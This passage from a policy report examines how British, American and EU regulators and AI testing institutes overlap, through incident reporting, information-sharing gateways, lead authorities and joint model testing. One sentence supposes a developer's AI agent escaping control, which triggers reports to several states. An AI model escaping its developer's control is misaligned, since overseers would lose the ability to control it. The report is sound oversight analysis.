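In early December the bill was still not law. Burnham promised to pass it after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had made possible. He also promised to table another amendment, which would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services. SC Media UK reported that the law firm Pinsent Masons expected the new system to be fully in effect by about 2029, so British companies may have few new duties for some time.

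The bill could also make a company answer to two regulators for the same data centre. Ofcom would regulate data centres, while the Information Commissioner already oversees cloud services under the cyber rules. Microsoft asked Parliament to exclude data centres that a company runs only to deliver its own regulated services, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

### American agencies and state laws

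In the United States, the overlap is mostly between federal bodies. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement, while the department's export-control bureau can restrict them. The classified hacking tests that President Trump ordered in June also repeat part of CAISI's work.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Nuclear weapon designs are secret, so neither a developer nor an ordinary tester can tell whether a model's answer about a warhead is dangerously accurate. The Energy Department's nuclear specialists can, and Anthropic has let them test its Claude models since 2024. CAISI could not take over that work without the department's secrets and people cleared to see them.

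State laws add their own reporting requirements. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting limit and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. A developer whose agent escaped could therefore have to report the same incident to several states, each with its own deadline and definitions.

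The FRONTIER Act would partly override these laws and set a federal deadline of 72 hours, which would make reporting simpler for companies. But California already has officials who receive the reports, and the federal office that would replace them does not exist yet. If the override took effect before that office was ready, developers might have nobody to report to.

California's law offers another way to avoid duplicate reports. The state's emergency services office can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and developers that follow the federal rule then satisfy the state's. If the federal government later weakened its rule, California could go back to requiring its own reports, which it could not do if federal law overrode the state's.

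### The European division of labour

The EU AI Act mainly makes the AI Office responsible for models and national authorities responsible for the products built on them. When one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office can supervise both.

The division is harder to apply when a small company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model. A national authority that suspects the tool of discriminating may need to know how the model works, but the model's developer may be in California. If the authority can't get the information itself, it can ask the AI Office, which must obtain it and pass on what is relevant within 30 days. National authorities will rarely need this procedure before the rules on high-risk systems take effect in December 2027.

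Some member states also have testing institutes. France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. It brings together existing bodies, including the national cyber security agency and the computer science institute Inria, and has no regulatory powers. INESIA and the AI Office could both test a model from Mistral AI, the leading French developer. The AI Office has few testers and could benefit from INESIA's help. But the French government wants Mistral to succeed, so other member states might not fully trust a favourable result from INESIA.

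### Dividing the work

Authorities can reduce these problems without merging. The simplest tool is a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement about who does what. The NCSC and the Information Commissioner signed one in September 2023, agreeing to coordinate their work on cyber incidents so that a company under attack would face fewer competing demands. Such agreements are quick to make and easy to change, but courts generally can't enforce them.

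An information gateway is a legal provision that lets one authority pass confidential information to another. Under British financial law, for example, officials commit an offence if they disclose confidential information received while regulating a bank, unless the law allows it. Treasury regulations list who may receive the information and for what purpose, so banks know in advance who might see it and officials know when they can legally share it.

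A gateway can also exclude some authorities. Telecompaper reported that the British government wanted to limit international sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That list leaves out Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which all have testing institutes that work with AISI.

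Governments can also name a lead authority. Under EU data protection law, a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main European base, so the Irish regulator leads on Meta. Regulators elsewhere can object to its draft decisions, and a board of all the national regulators settles disputes. In 2023 the board made the Irish regulator fine Meta €1.2 billion over transfers of data to the United States, although the regulator had not wanted to impose a fine. Without that check, companies would have good reason to base themselves wherever the lead authority was most lenient.

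Joint testing deals with duplicated work more directly. In November 2024 the American institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Nuclear experts could write the questions on nuclear weapons and the cyber agencies could devise the hacking tests, so a developer would not need to deal with each agency separately. Joint testing still requires every partner to be allowed to use the model. This was not a problem for AISI and CAISI with the open model Kimi K3, but a government can interrupt a partner's access to closed models, as the White House did in September.

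One country can also accept another's results. Since January 2024 Britain's medicines regulator has offered a faster route for drugs already approved by trusted regulators, including those of the United States, the EU and Japan. It aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 days in others, and it can still refuse. This would be harder with AI, because a drug is the same product in both countries, while a developer may release a different version of a model or use different safeguards in each. A British regulator would have to check that the foreign institute had tested the version on sale in Britain.

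### What a gateway may cost

If AISI could share information with a regulator, the regulator could act on dangers that a developer had failed to fix. But companies may tell AISI less if they know the regulator could see what they disclose, as the evidence from aviation suggests.

Suppose, using invented figures, that developers report 40 weaknesses a year to AISI and voluntarily fix 80 percent of them, or 32. With a gateway, the regulator hears about the other eight and gets half of them fixed, which raises the total to 36. But if the gateway leads companies to report only 35 weaknesses and leave the other five unfixed, they would fix only 31 or 32 even with the regulator's help, no more than without the gateway.

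If developers fixed only half of the problems they reported, the gateway would be much more valuable, and would do more good than harm unless reporting fell by at least a third. So the case for a gateway depends on how often companies leave known problems unfixed, which nobody outside AISI and the companies can currently measure.

The NCSC and the Information Commissioner have an agreement meant to help companies speak candidly to the NCSC. The NCSC does not pass on a company's confidential information without first asking for its consent, and the Commissioner undertook to consider rewarding cooperation with the NCSC when setting fines. A victim of a cyber attack can therefore ask for help without automatically reporting itself. This protection is more appropriate for victims than for a developer that wants to hide a dangerous flaw in its own product.

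Parliament could treat AISI's own test results differently from information that companies volunteer. A developer can't withhold a weakness that AISI's testers have already found, so sharing it with a regulator does less to discourage companies from being open. Information that an engineer offered in confidence could stay with AISI unless lives were at risk. The law would need to define that exception narrowly, or companies would assume that it covered everything.

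### Which designs reduce overlap

Voluntary testing creates the least overlap in powers because the institute has no powers. But it leaves information scattered, and AISI has to persuade someone else to act on each finding.

A separate regulator alongside a statutory institute would add another authority to an already crowded system. AISI would have a clear recipient for its findings, but the new regulator would need agreements with Ofcom, the Information Commissioner and the sector regulators. This arrangement would reduce overlap only if the same act created a legal gateway for sharing information and specified which authority leads after an incident.

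Putting the testers inside the regulator removes the handover between them but moves the boundary elsewhere. If Britain created both the human rights committee's single AI regulator and Lord Birt's single cyber regulator, both would have a claim to the hospital case, and two bodies would still be investigating one incident. The EU has the same difficulty with its division between models and products, although its 30-day procedure at least makes clear who has to ask whom.

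Licensed verifiers might save government testers some work, but they would not end duplicate testing. A large American developer could face questions about the same model from a verifier, an annual auditor, CAISI and the National Security Agency. The FRONTIER Act would reduce overlap in another way, by creating a single federal process for restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk and by overriding some state rules. Congress could add both provisions to any of the four designs, because neither depends on private testers.
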